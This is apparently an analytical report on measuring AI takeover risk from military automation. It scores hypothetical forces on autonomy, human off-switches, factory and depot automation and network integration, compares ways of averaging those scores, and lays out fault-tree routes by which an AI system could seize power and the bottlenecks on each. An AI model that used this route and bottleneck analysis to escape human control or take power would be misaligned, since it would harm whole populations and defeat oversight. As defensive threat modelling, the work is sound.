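A buried landmine needs no operator and cannot be ordered to stop, so it scores 1 on both autonomy and absence of human control. But it is nearly useless to an AI system seeking power, because the system could neither move it nor choose its targets. Lawyers have long faced this problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report criticism that a US definition of autonomous weapons is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

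Although a mine scores 0 on integration, a large minefield can still distort a force's scores if the analyst scores each measure separately. Suppose the force's linked weapons all have human crews. The mines raise its first two scores and the linked weapons raise its integration score, so the force looks dangerous on three measures even though no single weapon scores high on all three. The simplest remedy is to leave out weapons that cannot take new orders.

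US policy also excludes mines, but its other exclusions make it a poor guide to what an analyst should count. A March 2026 Congressional Research Service primer lists unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities among the directive's exclusions, and an AI system trying to seize power could use both.

Suppose a computer proposes targets, and a weapon fires only if an operator approves each one within five seconds. Strictly, the score for absence of human control is 0. But if the operator approves almost everything, an AI system that proposed the targets could direct the weapon without disobeying anyone.

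An exercise could test whether an operator can withhold approval in time, by mixing false targets with real ones and counting how many false ones the operator rejects before the deadline. If nine out of ten false targets got through, a cautious analyst would score the weapon at 0.9, because the operator would have little control over it. Looking only at the weapon would miss AI's role in other steps. Tan observes that in the war in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires.

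Some weapons also change category between missions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a single loitering munition may switch between a mode in which people authorize attacks and one in which AI carries them out. An AI system that had seized the munition would choose the mode itself. The score should therefore reflect the least controlled mode that software alone can select, even if the owners never use it.

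A force that runs through one network scores high on integration because an AI system that got into the network could reach most of the weapons. The same network may also let people switch the force off from a single place, depending on how the weapons behave when they lose their link. If drones land, cutting the network disarms them, but if they carry on with their last orders, cutting it only prevents anyone from calling them back.

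Armed forces have a strong reason to want drones that can keep operating without a radio link, because their enemies jam those links. IMD reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A drone that can finish its attack under jamming can probably also finish it after its owner has cut the link. Integration and absence of human control may therefore rise together, but one may also rise while the other falls, so the analyst has to check what happens after a disconnection.

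**Size and opposition.** A score based on shares leaves out the size of a force. Ten drones, all autonomous, score 1 on autonomy, while a far more dangerous force of 100,000 drones, half of them autonomous, scores 0.5. A share also leaves out the opposing side. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault without soldiers that Russian drones defeated. Any set of scores should therefore include the number of weapons in the force and an estimate of the forces that would resist them.

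### Figures for real forces

No armed force appears to publish any of the five shares. The figures below are among the nearest substitutes.

**Autonomy.** Drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to Ukraine's former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). ArmyInform (2026), in *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, attributes 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October to Ukrainian attack drones. Both figures record the weapon used and omit the pilot. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*, credits pilots with the 2,699 Russian infantry that the drone forces reported killed or wounded in the first five days of October. Most of the strikes counted in the 95 percent might not happen without pilots.

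Another Ukrainian figure comes closer to measuring labor. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces make up 2.5 percent of military personnel and account for 35 percent of the targets hit, according to Radio Liberty's 2026 Ukrainian-language article *Сили безпілотних систем*. If both numbers are right, these troops hit about 21 times as many targets per person as everyone else in the armed forces. That ratio shows remarkable productivity, but it doesn't measure autonomy, which under the removal test depends on what would happen without these troops.

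Public evidence is thinner for China. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 AI-enabled or uncrewed military systems from various countries, based on public data from 2019 to 2024. Three are Chinese: a language model for command, a drone that carries swarms of smaller ones, and a patrol ship. All three had been demonstrated, but none had entered service. The list leaves out secret and more recent systems, and it doesn't measure how much of China's combat output such systems supply.

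**Absence of human control.** The best public evidence for this measure is a rule rather than a number. The US directive requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The Congressional Research Service notes that this does not require manual control. Tan writes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that a 2016 US statement to the United Nations called it deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the situation.

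On Tan's reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorize any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has never said outright that it fields none. The US score should record what the weapons would do if someone broke the rules on design and authorization, so those rules do not by themselves justify a low score. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a related worry, asking how the Pentagon was guarding against foreign adversaries who manipulate such weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm.

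The rule may change. In July 2026 the Pentagon was partway through a 90-day review of the directive. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would write the phrase about human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

**Production automation.** IMD reports that Ukraine made 2.2 million drones in 2024 and 4.5 million in 2025. Those totals don't measure labor. A country can double its output by automating its plants or by hiring twice as many people, and the removal test would give opposite results in the two cases. To score a munitions plant, an analyst would need to know how many people work at each step and which steps would stop without them.

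IMD also reports that Chinese companies made nearly 90 percent of the humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025. Such robots could one day do the manual steps that remain in factories, so the figure is relevant to how quickly China could raise its score, but it is not evidence that the score is high now. Cotra, who expects rapid progress in robotics, concedes that current humanoids are not very useful.

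**Sustainment automation.** Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defense Ministry data reported in *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). Farr (2026) estimates in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* that supply and evacuation make up about 19 of every 20 robot tasks in the units with the most robots.

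The monthly totals leave out the trips that soldiers and trucks still make, so they can't be used to calculate the robots' share of all trips. They also leave out the people who operate and assist the robots. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* describes the machines as remotely operated, and its photograph shows soldiers helping one that had driven onto sandy ground. A robot that sometimes needs soldiers to free it still depends on people, as does the shell plant with one manual step.

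Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and says the losses have forced Russia to use troops and armor for supply runs. Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. The score depends on what the robots could do without soldiers. Even if the higher count is correct, Ukraine's account is evidence only that soldiers can apparently fill in for lost robots.

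**Integration.** The United States plans to bring its scattered drone programs under a single headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of November 30, 2026 sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to reach initial operational capability. A shared headquarters makes shared software more likely, but the drones could still run on dozens of systems that cannot exchange orders.

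The US Navy's Overmatch project aims to connect "every sensor to every shooter," in the words of the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. This goal has no published percentage, and it doesn't specify whether a link would carry commands or only information about targets. The same doubt applies to Ukraine's battlefield network, Delta, which had recorded about 112,000 ground-robot missions by early September 2026. An AI system inside Delta might be able to see much of the war, but it could not necessarily steer the robots whose missions Delta records.

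### Forces A, B and C

No real force has a published set of scores, so this report tests the methods for combining scores on three invented forces. Their scores are exact only because they are invented. For a real force, each measure should be estimated as a range, often a wide one.

| Force | Autonomy | Absence of human control | Production automation | Sustainment automation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
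| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Together, these five scores are the force's profile. Force A has mostly self-directing weapons that its commanders would struggle to stop, and one AI system could command 60 percent of them. People still make the weapons and keep them running. If the factory workers left, production over the next 30 days would fall to a tenth of normal, and if the support crews left, repair, fuel and supply work would fall just as far.

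Force C is close to the reverse. Its factories and depots would run almost as well without their workers, but soldiers operate most of its weapons, and nine tenths of the force would stop fighting if ordered to. Force B is half automated in every respect.

A profile doesn't show how much the shares overlap. An AI system planning a seizure would want weapons that are at once autonomous, impossible for people to stop, and linked to the network. In Force A, 10% of combat output comes from weapons that need operators, 20% from weapons that people could stop, and 40% from weapons with no usable link. If no weapon belongs to more than one of these groups, they rule out 70% of the output and leave the AI system with 30%. If the groups overlap as much as possible, they rule out only 40% and leave 60%.

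The same arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 0.5 for Force B. Half of its weapons could have all three properties, or no weapon might have more than two. For Force C the range is 0 to 0.1, because people could stop nine tenths of the force regardless of its other two properties. An inspector could replace each range with a single figure by recording the three properties together for each type of weapon, instead of totalling each property separately across the whole force.

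## Averaging the measures: weights and what they mean

Forces A, B and C have very different profiles, but the five scores in each add up to 2.5, so all three forces average 0.50. The average doesn't show that Force A depends mainly on its workers and Force C mainly on its soldiers. Other ways of averaging give the forces different scores, but the ranking depends on the method.

### Building a composite index

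The usual guide to this work is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote for people who rank countries on matters such as innovation or sustainability. It sets out ten steps, the first of which is to develop a framework that defines the thing to be measured and its parts. For an AI takeover, most of that framework comes from the routes by which it could happen.

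The analyst then selects measures, ideally for their relevance rather than their availability. The OECD warns against mixing inputs with outputs, as when an index of innovation performance adds research spending to the number of new products. The same problem would arise if a military index added spending on repair robots to the share of repairs that would continue without people.

The next problem is missing data, and nearly all the data on armed forces are missing. Filling gaps with estimates is called imputation. The OECD quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called the idea "both seductive and dangerous" because it can lull people into believing that the data are complete.

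The removal test has already normalized the measures by putting them on one scale. The analyst then gives each measure a weight and combines the weighted scores by a rule. Finally, the analyst does a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with other defensible choices to see whether the ranking changes.

The most widespread rule is the weighted arithmetic mean. If x₁ to x₅ are the five scores, and w₁ to w₅ are weights that add up to 1, then:

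arithmetic index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

geometric index = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃ × x₄^w₄ × x₅^w₅

With equal weights, each w is 0.2, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the scores. For Force A, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.00432, and its fifth root is about 0.34.

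The geometric mean penalizes uneven profiles. In the OECD's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14.

| Rule and weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic, 0.1 of weight moved from production to autonomy | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
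| Arithmetic, 0.1 of weight moved from autonomy to production | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Geometric, equal weights | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Geometric, 0.1 of weight moved from production to autonomy | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Force B stays at 0.50 in every row because its five measures are all 0.50. Forces A and C change places when a tenth of the total weight moves from one measure to another. If each weight can range from 0.1 to 0.3, the arithmetic indices of Forces A and C can each range from 0.35 to 0.65, and the weights that give A its highest index give C its lowest.

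The same happens with real indices. The OECD tried several methods on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which has eight indicators, for 23 countries. With equal weights, South Korea came fifth by the arithmetic mean and sixteenth by the geometric mean. Changing only the weights moved Norway between fifth and sixteenth. The order of two countries holds under any choice of weights only when one scores at least as high as the other on every measure, and in that case the order is clear without an index.

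### A weight is a rate of exchange

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that the weights in an arithmetic mean determine how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. They do not represent the importance of each measure, though people who set weights usually ask which measures matter most. If a force's score on measure j falls by a small amount, the index falls by w_j times that amount. Each unit of increase in the score on another measure, r, adds w_r to the index, so restoring the index requires a rise in r that is w_j/w_r times as large as the fall in j.

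The rate at which one measure makes up for another also depends on their units, although their importance does not. In Munda and Nardo's illustration, the builders of a sustainability index decide that 100 million euros of GDP makes up for losing one percentage point of protected species. For a country of a million people, that is 100 euros per head. If the builders switch from total GDP to GDP per head, they must make its weight a million times larger relative to the weight on species, even though their view of GDP's importance hasn't changed.

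With equal weights on the five military measures, a loss on one can be offset by an equal gain on another. If Force A's sustainment fell from 0.1 to 0 and its autonomy rose from 0.9 to 1, its index would stay at 0.50. This would make sense as a measure of danger only if better drones made up for having nobody to repair them.

More drones could make up for missing mechanics, to some extent. If a tenth of the working drones broke down each day and none were repaired, a fleet of 1,000 would shrink to about 42 after 30 days. An AI system that needed 1,000 working drones on the last day would therefore have to start with about 23,600. Every tenfold increase in the fleet would add about 22 days. If the seizure took only three days, the fleet would lose about 27 percent of its drones, and the missing mechanics would hardly matter. If the AI system had to hold the country for a year, no fleet anyone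 could build would be large enough.

The number of extra drones needed to make up for a lack of mechanics therefore depends on how long the force has to last, but the weights fix a single rate of exchange between measures. The index doesn't count the extra drones in the example, because all five measures are shares and don't reflect the size of the fleet. Instead, a higher proportion of self-directing drones offsets a low score on repairs, even though those drones would break down just as often.

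New drones can substitute for repairs. A force that uses each drone once needs few mechanics, as long as the factory keeps up. Production and sustainment can therefore make up for each other within limits, but neither can offset a commander's ability to switch the drones off.

The arithmetic mean also requires what economists call preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between two measures must not depend on the levels of the others. The OECD gives an example where a similar assumption fails. Several acidifying pollutants together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Autonomy and integration probably interact too, because a self-directing weapon is little use to an AI system that cannot reach it. Autonomy should then count for more in a well-connected force than in a poorly connected one, and no fixed set of weights can reflect that.

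The geometric mean does better here because the trade-off between measures depends on their scores. Raising Force A's sustainment from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise its geometric index by 15 percent, while raising its autonomy from 0.9 to 1 would add only 2 percent. Either change would raise the arithmetic index by 0.02. The weights in a geometric mean still set trade-offs, as the OECD points out, but they apply to proportional changes. With equal weights, doubling one score makes up for halving another.

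The geometric index can still give odd results. If Force A's sustainment score fell to 0.01, meaning that practically all repair, fuel and supply work would end when the support crews left, its index would be 0.21. That is higher than the index of a force scoring 0.2 on everything. If its sustainment score fell to 0.001, the index would drop to 0.13, a large change for a difference that no inspector could measure. At exactly 0, the index would be 0 whatever the other scores. An index of 0 is reasonable if an AI system has to do without people, but badly wrong if the system can force them to keep working.

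### Where the weights could come from

Some indices can use market prices as weights. GDP, for example, combines cars and haircuts using what people pay for them. Autonomy in repairs has no market price, so a military index has to get its weights some other way.

Most composite indices use equal weights, according to the OECD, which adds that they can disguise a lack of evidence for any weights. An equally weighted average also depends on how the analyst divides the subject into measures. Suppose an analyst splits production into weapons and munitions and gives both the old production score. Production now counts twice among six measures, so Force A's average falls to 0.43 and Force C's rises to 0.57, although neither force has changed.

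**Expert judgment.** In the budget allocation method, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the measures. The OECD thinks this works for up to 10 or 12 indicators, so five should be manageable. It also notes that experts may give points to whatever they think needs urgent action. These points express importance, but the formula uses them as trade-off rates between measures. An expert alarmed by autonomous weapons might give most of the points to autonomy without having thought about how large a change in repair capacity should offset a given change in autonomy.

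Munda and Nardo favor asking an expert directly how much of one measure offsets a change in another, which they call the trade-off method. The analyst describes two forces that differ on only two measures and adjusts one score until the expert finds them equally dangerous. Four such comparisons are enough to fix five weights, given that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose an expert considers a force that scores 0.5 on both autonomy and sustainment. She says that if autonomy rose to 0.6, sustainment would have to fall to 0.3 for the danger to stay the same. Her answer gives autonomy twice the weight of sustainment. Under the same weights, if Force A's autonomy rose from 0.9 to 1, its sustainment would have to fall from 0.1 to −0.1, which is impossible. Her judgment about the first force may have been sensible, but the formula goes wrong because it applies her trade-off to forces she wasn't considering.

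Munda and Nardo say the method also can't be used if the scores are uncertain, and the scores for armed forces are. No expert has ever seen an AI takeover, so nobody can find out whose weights were right.

The best source for statistical weights would be past outcomes, but there are no past AI takeovers to fit. There have been many coups, but people carried them out, so automation would be close to zero in nearly every case, leaving too little variation to estimate its effect.

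Analysts can derive weights without data on outcomes by using principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of measures that vary most across countries. The OECD cautions that correlations do not necessarily show how much a measure influences the thing of interest, and that the method gives little weight to any measure that doesn't move with the rest. If the world's armed forces automated rapidly but their governments all insisted on a working off-switch, the score for absence of human control would stay low everywhere while the other four scores rose. Principal components analysis would then give that measure almost no weight, even though the off-switches might be the main thing preventing a takeover.

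Another statistical method, "benefit of the doubt," compares each country with the best in the sample, using the weights that give that country its highest relative score. In a risk index, each force therefore gets the weights that make it look most dangerous. Force A ranks first if all the weight is on autonomy, and Force C ranks first if it is all on production. Force B ties for first if absence of human control and production each get half the weight. All three therefore receive the maximum score. The OECD lists this as a drawback of the method, because many countries are likely to tie for first when the weights have no limits.

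Correlated measures lead to double counting under all of these methods. A drone that can navigate without a radio link is likely to raise the scores for both autonomy and absence of human control. With equal weights, that one technical change affects two fifths of the index. General-purpose robots could similarly raise the scores for both production and sustainment.

A common remedy is to give correlated measures less weight, but the OECD advises against deciding this by statistics alone. Its example is an index of how ready businesses are for the internet. The share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they may still measure different things. The same caution applies to production and sustainment. Even if the two nearly always rise together, an analyst would want to know if a country had factories without repair depots, or depots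 without factories.

### Which rankings survive a change of units

In *Meaningful environmental indices*, Ebert and Welsch (2004) call an index meaningful if its ranking of two situations stays the same whatever units the analyst uses. In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, the economist Heinz Welsch illustrates the problem of rankings that depend on units with Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have declined.

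Phosphorus and nitrogen both over-fertilize water, and a kiloton of phosphorus has about the same effect as ten kilotons of nitrogen. An analyst could therefore express the phosphorus for the two years as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The arithmetic mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, and pollution seems to have grown. The geometric mean falls either way, from 253.5 to 249.0 before the conversion and from 801.6 to 787.4 after it. Multiplying one pollutant by ten multiplies the geometric mean for both years by the same factor, so it can't change which year has the higher mean.

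The general result depends on how freely an analyst could rescale the measures. It covers rules whose output varies smoothly with the measures and never falls when a measure rises.

| Scales of the measures | Example | Rules whose rankings survive |
|---|---|---|
| True zero, a separate unit for each | Kilograms of one pollutant, tons of another | Geometric mean |
| True zero, one shared unit | Everything in tons | Arithmetic mean, geometric mean and some others |
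| Movable zero, steps of the same size | Temperatures in Celsius and in kelvin | Arithmetic mean |
| Movable zero, steps of different sizes | Temperatures in Celsius and in Fahrenheit | None that combines the measures |

In the last row, an index can only follow one measure and ignore the others. Welsch adds that this also holds when an index mixes types, as some water-quality indices do by combining temperature with pollutant quantities.

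Ordered levels are harder to average than temperatures because any increasing set of numbers can label them. No averaging rule can therefore combine levels of autonomy with a measure such as hours of maintenance and give a ranking that doesn't depend on the labels.

One way to avoid this is to count measures instead of adding scores. Force A scores higher than Force B on autonomy, absence of human control and integration, and lower on the other two, so A wins by three to two. A beats Force C by the same margin, and B also beats C. Munda and Nardo recommend rules built on such pairwise comparisons whenever weights are meant to express importance, because a measure's weight then works like a number of votes.

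Counting has its own problems. In Welsch's example with three pollutants, pollution increases from the first year to the second and from the second to the third, yet is lower in the third year than in the first. Counting also ignores the size of a gap, so Force A would still beat Force B even if Force A's production and sustainment fell to 0.

The five shares avoid the problem with units. They run from 0 for none to 1 for all, whether an analyst counts munitions in tons or in shells, so they need no rescaling. Both means pass Ebert and Welsch's test, so the test is no basis for choosing between them, and passing it is not evidence that either mean ranks forces by danger.

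The result can still depend on whether the scores measure automation or dependence on people, which is 1 minus the automation score. With the arithmetic mean, switching to dependence reverses the order of the forces, so the danger ranking stays the same. The geometric mean of dependence is 0.37 for Force A, 0.50 for Force B and 0.34 for Force C. Force B depends on people the most by this measure, which should make it the least dangerous of the three, but the geometric mean of automation made it the most dangerous. The geometric mean of automation is easier to defend, since a low score anywhere can be an obstacle to a takeover. But the analyst has to make that argument about how takeovers work before choosing the formula.

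### The AI Safety Clock

IMD's AI Safety Clock raises the same questions about weights and units. IMD (2024) modeled it on the Doomsday Clock, which expresses the danger of nuclear war and other catastrophes as minutes to midnight. IMD started the clock at 29 minutes in September 2024, moved it to 26 three months later, and then to 24. In September 2025 it moved to 20, which IMD (2025) called the largest single adjustment so far. The March 2026 reading of 18 minutes was still on IMD's page that September.

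IMD is fairly open about what goes into the clock. Its staff follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds through a proprietary dashboard, do further research by hand, and add expert opinion. They assume regulation could slow the clock or turn it back. But IMD's methodology statement gives no weights for sophistication, autonomy and execution, and no formula for converting the evidence into minutes.

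Outsiders can't reproduce a reading of IMD's clock or work out how much each factor contributed to it. When IMD moved the clock by two minutes in March, it cited the Pentagon's plans for AI alongside four major model releases within 25 days, the spread of AI agents in offices, advances in humanoid robots, and diverging regulation in Europe and the United States. Nobody outside IMD can tell whether the military developments accounted for most of the two minutes or almost none.

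The missing formula matters more because IMD's own reasoning doesn't fit an average. IMD argues that sophistication and autonomy are especially risky in combination, and that even a system with plenty of both poses a limited risk if it can't act on the physical world. If so, high scores for sophistication and autonomy can't make up for a low score on the third dimension, as they would in an arithmetic mean. The experts may well take this into account when they set the clock, but readers can't check without the formula.

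IMD describes the minutes as a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to the point where uncontrolled AI could do significant harm. The readings are best treated as ordered levels, because nothing shows that the step from 29 to 28 represents as much added danger as the step from 19 to 18. The minutes are not units of probability or time. IMD does not forecast when the clock will reach midnight, though it advanced 11 minutes in its first 18 months and at that pace would get there around August 2028.

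Minutes on different clocks aren't comparable either. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reports that the Doomsday Clock reached 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, with AI among the reasons, and that the furthest it has ever been from midnight is 17 minutes, in 1991. On that scale, IMD's 18 minutes would be the safest reading since the Doomsday Clock began in 1947.

IMD has named some developments that could move the clock next, such as AI agents that run continuously across organizations with minimal human oversight. If it also said in advance how many minutes each one would move the clock, readers could check the next move against those numbers.

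### What averaging is good for

One advantage of averaging is that errors partly cancel. If an analyst's five scores are each off by about 0.1, and the errors are independent, an equally weighted mean is off by only about 0.045. That would make small year-to-year changes in a force easier to detect. The errors may not be independent, though. An analyst who overestimates a country's robots will probably score both production and sustainment too high, and averaging won't remove an error the two scores share.

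An average can also miss a trend. Suppose that over five years Force A buys many crewed aircraft and automates its depots, so that autonomy falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and sustainment rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Its arithmetic index stays at 0.50, even though the force has become harder to seize without the help of its pilots and easier to keep running without its mechanics. A government would want to know about both changes.

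The OECD emphasizes that people find one number easier to interpret than a set of indicators, and that a published ranking attracts attention that can hold governments to account. The IMD clock's reading of 18 minutes, for example, fits in a headline. But the OECD also warns that an index can disguise serious failings in some dimensions, and those failings matter most here. A minister who is told only that the index is 0.50 can't tell whether to protect the off-switches or keep mechanics employed.

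The most persuasive argument for an index is that it makes analysts weigh the measures consistently and write down the weights, so other people can object to them. Analysts who compare forces without a formula still weigh one measure against another, but they do it in their heads, and they may do it differently for a rival's army than for their own. The OECD accepts that there is no objective way to choose weights, but thinks an index can still be valid if the whole process is transparent.

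Writing down the weights makes explicit how large a gain on one measure offsets a given loss on another. Few analysts would defend the same trade-offs for a three-day seizure and a year of occupation, so they would need at least a separate set of weights for each route to takeover. No set of weights would work for a route on which every measure is indispensable, because any weighted arithmetic mean lets a gain on one measure offset the loss of another.

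Averaging works within a single measure when the parts can replace one another. If a country has ten plants making the same shell, and each could keep supplying the army if the others closed, the national production score is the average of the ten plants' scores, weighted by each plant's share of total output, which an inspector can count. If each plant makes a different component of the shell, the average is wrong because one plant that relies on manual work can stop production of the whole shell, just as one manual step can stop a production line.

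## Finding the measure that limits a takeover

If ten plants each make a different component of a shell, an army gets only as many shells as the slowest plant allows. Economists call this fixed-proportion production. It follows a minimum rule, under which output equals the smallest input, with each input counted by how many finished products it could supply. An airfield with crews for 30 flights, fuel for 20 and bombs for 8 can launch only 8 bombing missions, and adding crews would not change that.

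An analyst can score a route to takeover in the same way if an AI system would need every function on it. The route's score is the lowest measure among those functions, and that measure is the bottleneck.

The minimum and the two averages are all special cases of one formula:

index = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + w₃x₃^r + w₄x₄^r + w₅x₅^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. The index approaches the arithmetic mean as σ grows without limit, the geometric mean as σ nears 1, and the lowest score as σ nears 0. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, Force A's index is 0.21, between its lowest score of 0.1 and its geometric mean of 0.34.

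Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set σ below 1 for the whole US economy. This makes every task a "weak link": the scarcest task limits total output, even if the output of every other task is unlimited. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the private sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even though the machines already in use kept improving. The estimate depends on their assumption about σ and on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks had been automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic." Still, it illustrates that a better machine achieves little when people still do the next step.

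The minimum rule applies to an AI system that wants to rule a country, because it would need every link to hold and its opponents could stop it by breaking one. The rule doesn't apply to a system that only wants to cripple the country, which could attack whichever link was easiest to break. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even while they slow its benefits, because damaging one link can do great harm.

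### The routes as a fault tree

An AI system has to succeed on only one route, so the easiest route matters most. Engineers combine "all of these" and "any of these" conditions in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted "top event" and works down through its possible causes. As *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) explains, the event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while an OR gate needs at least one. A third type of gate requires some minimum number, such as any two of five.

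Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early fault tree for AI. A catastrophe in their model requires six conditions to hold together, including that containment fails and that human attempts to give the system safe goals fail. They assigned no probabilities because many of the values were highly uncertain. Their tree mostly concerns whether a dangerous system exists and what it wants. A tree for the military measures covers access and success:

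- **An AI system takes power** (OR gate)
  - **Route 1: seize a force and keep people at work** (AND gate)
    - Autonomy, absence of human control, integration
  - **Route 2: seize a force and do without people** (AND gate)
    - All five measures
  - **Route 3: build a new force** (AND gate)
    - Production automation, sustainment automation
  - **Route 4: win without automated force**
    - None of the five measures

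Engineers usually put probabilities into a fault tree. The five scores are shares, so the analyst instead takes the lowest score at each AND gate and the highest at the OR gate.

The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the combinations of causes that are just enough to bring about the top event. The three measures on Route 1 form one set and the two on Route 3 form another. The five on Route 2 do not form a minimal cut set, because they include both of the others. Route 2 can therefore never score higher than Route 1, and deleting it would not change the result at the top. It should still be listed separately, because a general strike could not undo a takeover by that route.

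A government could block these three routes by keeping two scores close to zero, one from Route 1 and one from Route 3. Reliable off-switches and depots that can't work without mechanics would be enough, though Route 4 would stay open.

A fault tree contains only the routes somebody thought of. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, whose parts engineers understood well. They consider the method a poor fit for AI unless analysts adapt it heavily, because it assumes people can list in advance the ways a system might fail. If the tree omits a route, its highest score may be too low.

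### Forces A, B and C by route

The table gives each force's score on the three routes that depend on the measures, with the binding bottleneck in parentheses.

| Force | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (integration) | 0.1 (production and sustainment) | 0.1 (production and sustainment) | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 (all three tie) | 0.5 (all five tie) | 0.5 (both tie) | 0.5 |
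| C | 0.1 (absence of human control) | 0.1 (absence of human control) | 0.9 (both tie) | 0.9 |

Force A scores highest on Route 1, Force B on Route 2 and Force C on Route 3. If an analyst takes each force's highest value, Force B comes last. The geometric mean with equal weights puts Force B first, because it has no low score. But having no low score matters only on Route 2, where an AI system needs everything the scores measure.

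Only changes that ease a bottleneck would raise a route's score. Raising Force A's autonomy from 0.9 to 1 would not alter its score on any route. Linking more of its weapons would raise its Route 1 score, but only up to 0.8, where absence of human control becomes the limit. On Route 2, production and sustainment are tied at 0.1, so automating the factories would not raise the score unless the depots were automated too.

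The last column needs more caution than the other three because it compares different quantities, and comparisons within a single route are safer. Force A's 0.6 is a share of existing weapons, while Force C's 0.9 is a share of factory and depot work. An AI system on Route 3 would still have to gain control of the factories, design the weapons and avoid attention while it built them. If those steps are hard enough, Force C might be the least dangerous of the three.

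A low score doesn't rule out a takeover by that route either. If a tenth of an army is enough for a coup, as in Davidson's illustration, then Force C's score of 0.1 on Route 1 could be just sufficient.

### How much of a force has all three properties

Force A's Route 1 score of 0.6 is an upper limit, because its autonomous weapons, its unstoppable weapons and its linked weapons may not be the same weapons. Given its profile, the share with all three properties could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

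The same reasoning applies to any three shares a, b and c. Their overlap is at most the smallest share. It is at least 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) − (1 − c) = a + b + c − 2, or 0 if that number is negative.

Multiplying Force A's three shares gives 0.43, which would be the share of the force with all three properties if the properties were unrelated, but they probably aren't. Drones built to fight through jamming are likely to be both autonomous and hard to stop, but some will have no link for an AI system to use, which lowers the overlap. A country that buys one model of networked drone in huge numbers may have all three properties in the same machines.

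An inspector who can check only two of the three properties together for each type of weapon should generally leave out the one with the highest score, because it rules out the fewest weapons. For Force A, that means leaving out autonomy and checking absence of human control together with integration. If half of the force's output comes from linked weapons that people can't stop, the share with all three properties must be between 0.4 and 0.5, because only a tenth of all output comes from weapons that need operators. Checking autonomy together with absence of human control might not narrow the range.

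These bounds don't extend to production and sustainment, which are shares of factory output and support work, not of the weapons themselves.

### Endurance without upkeep

Missing mechanics limit an AI system only after enough machines have broken down. Suppose a fleet halves every 10 days without maintenance, and an AI system needs a quarter of it to hold power. The fleet falls to a half after 10 days and to a quarter after 20, so upkeep becomes the binding bottleneck after day 20. Before then, better sustainment would make no difference. The general formula is:

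days of endurance = halving time × log₂(1 ÷ share of the fleet needed)

If the AI system needed only a tenth of the fleet, it could last 33 days.

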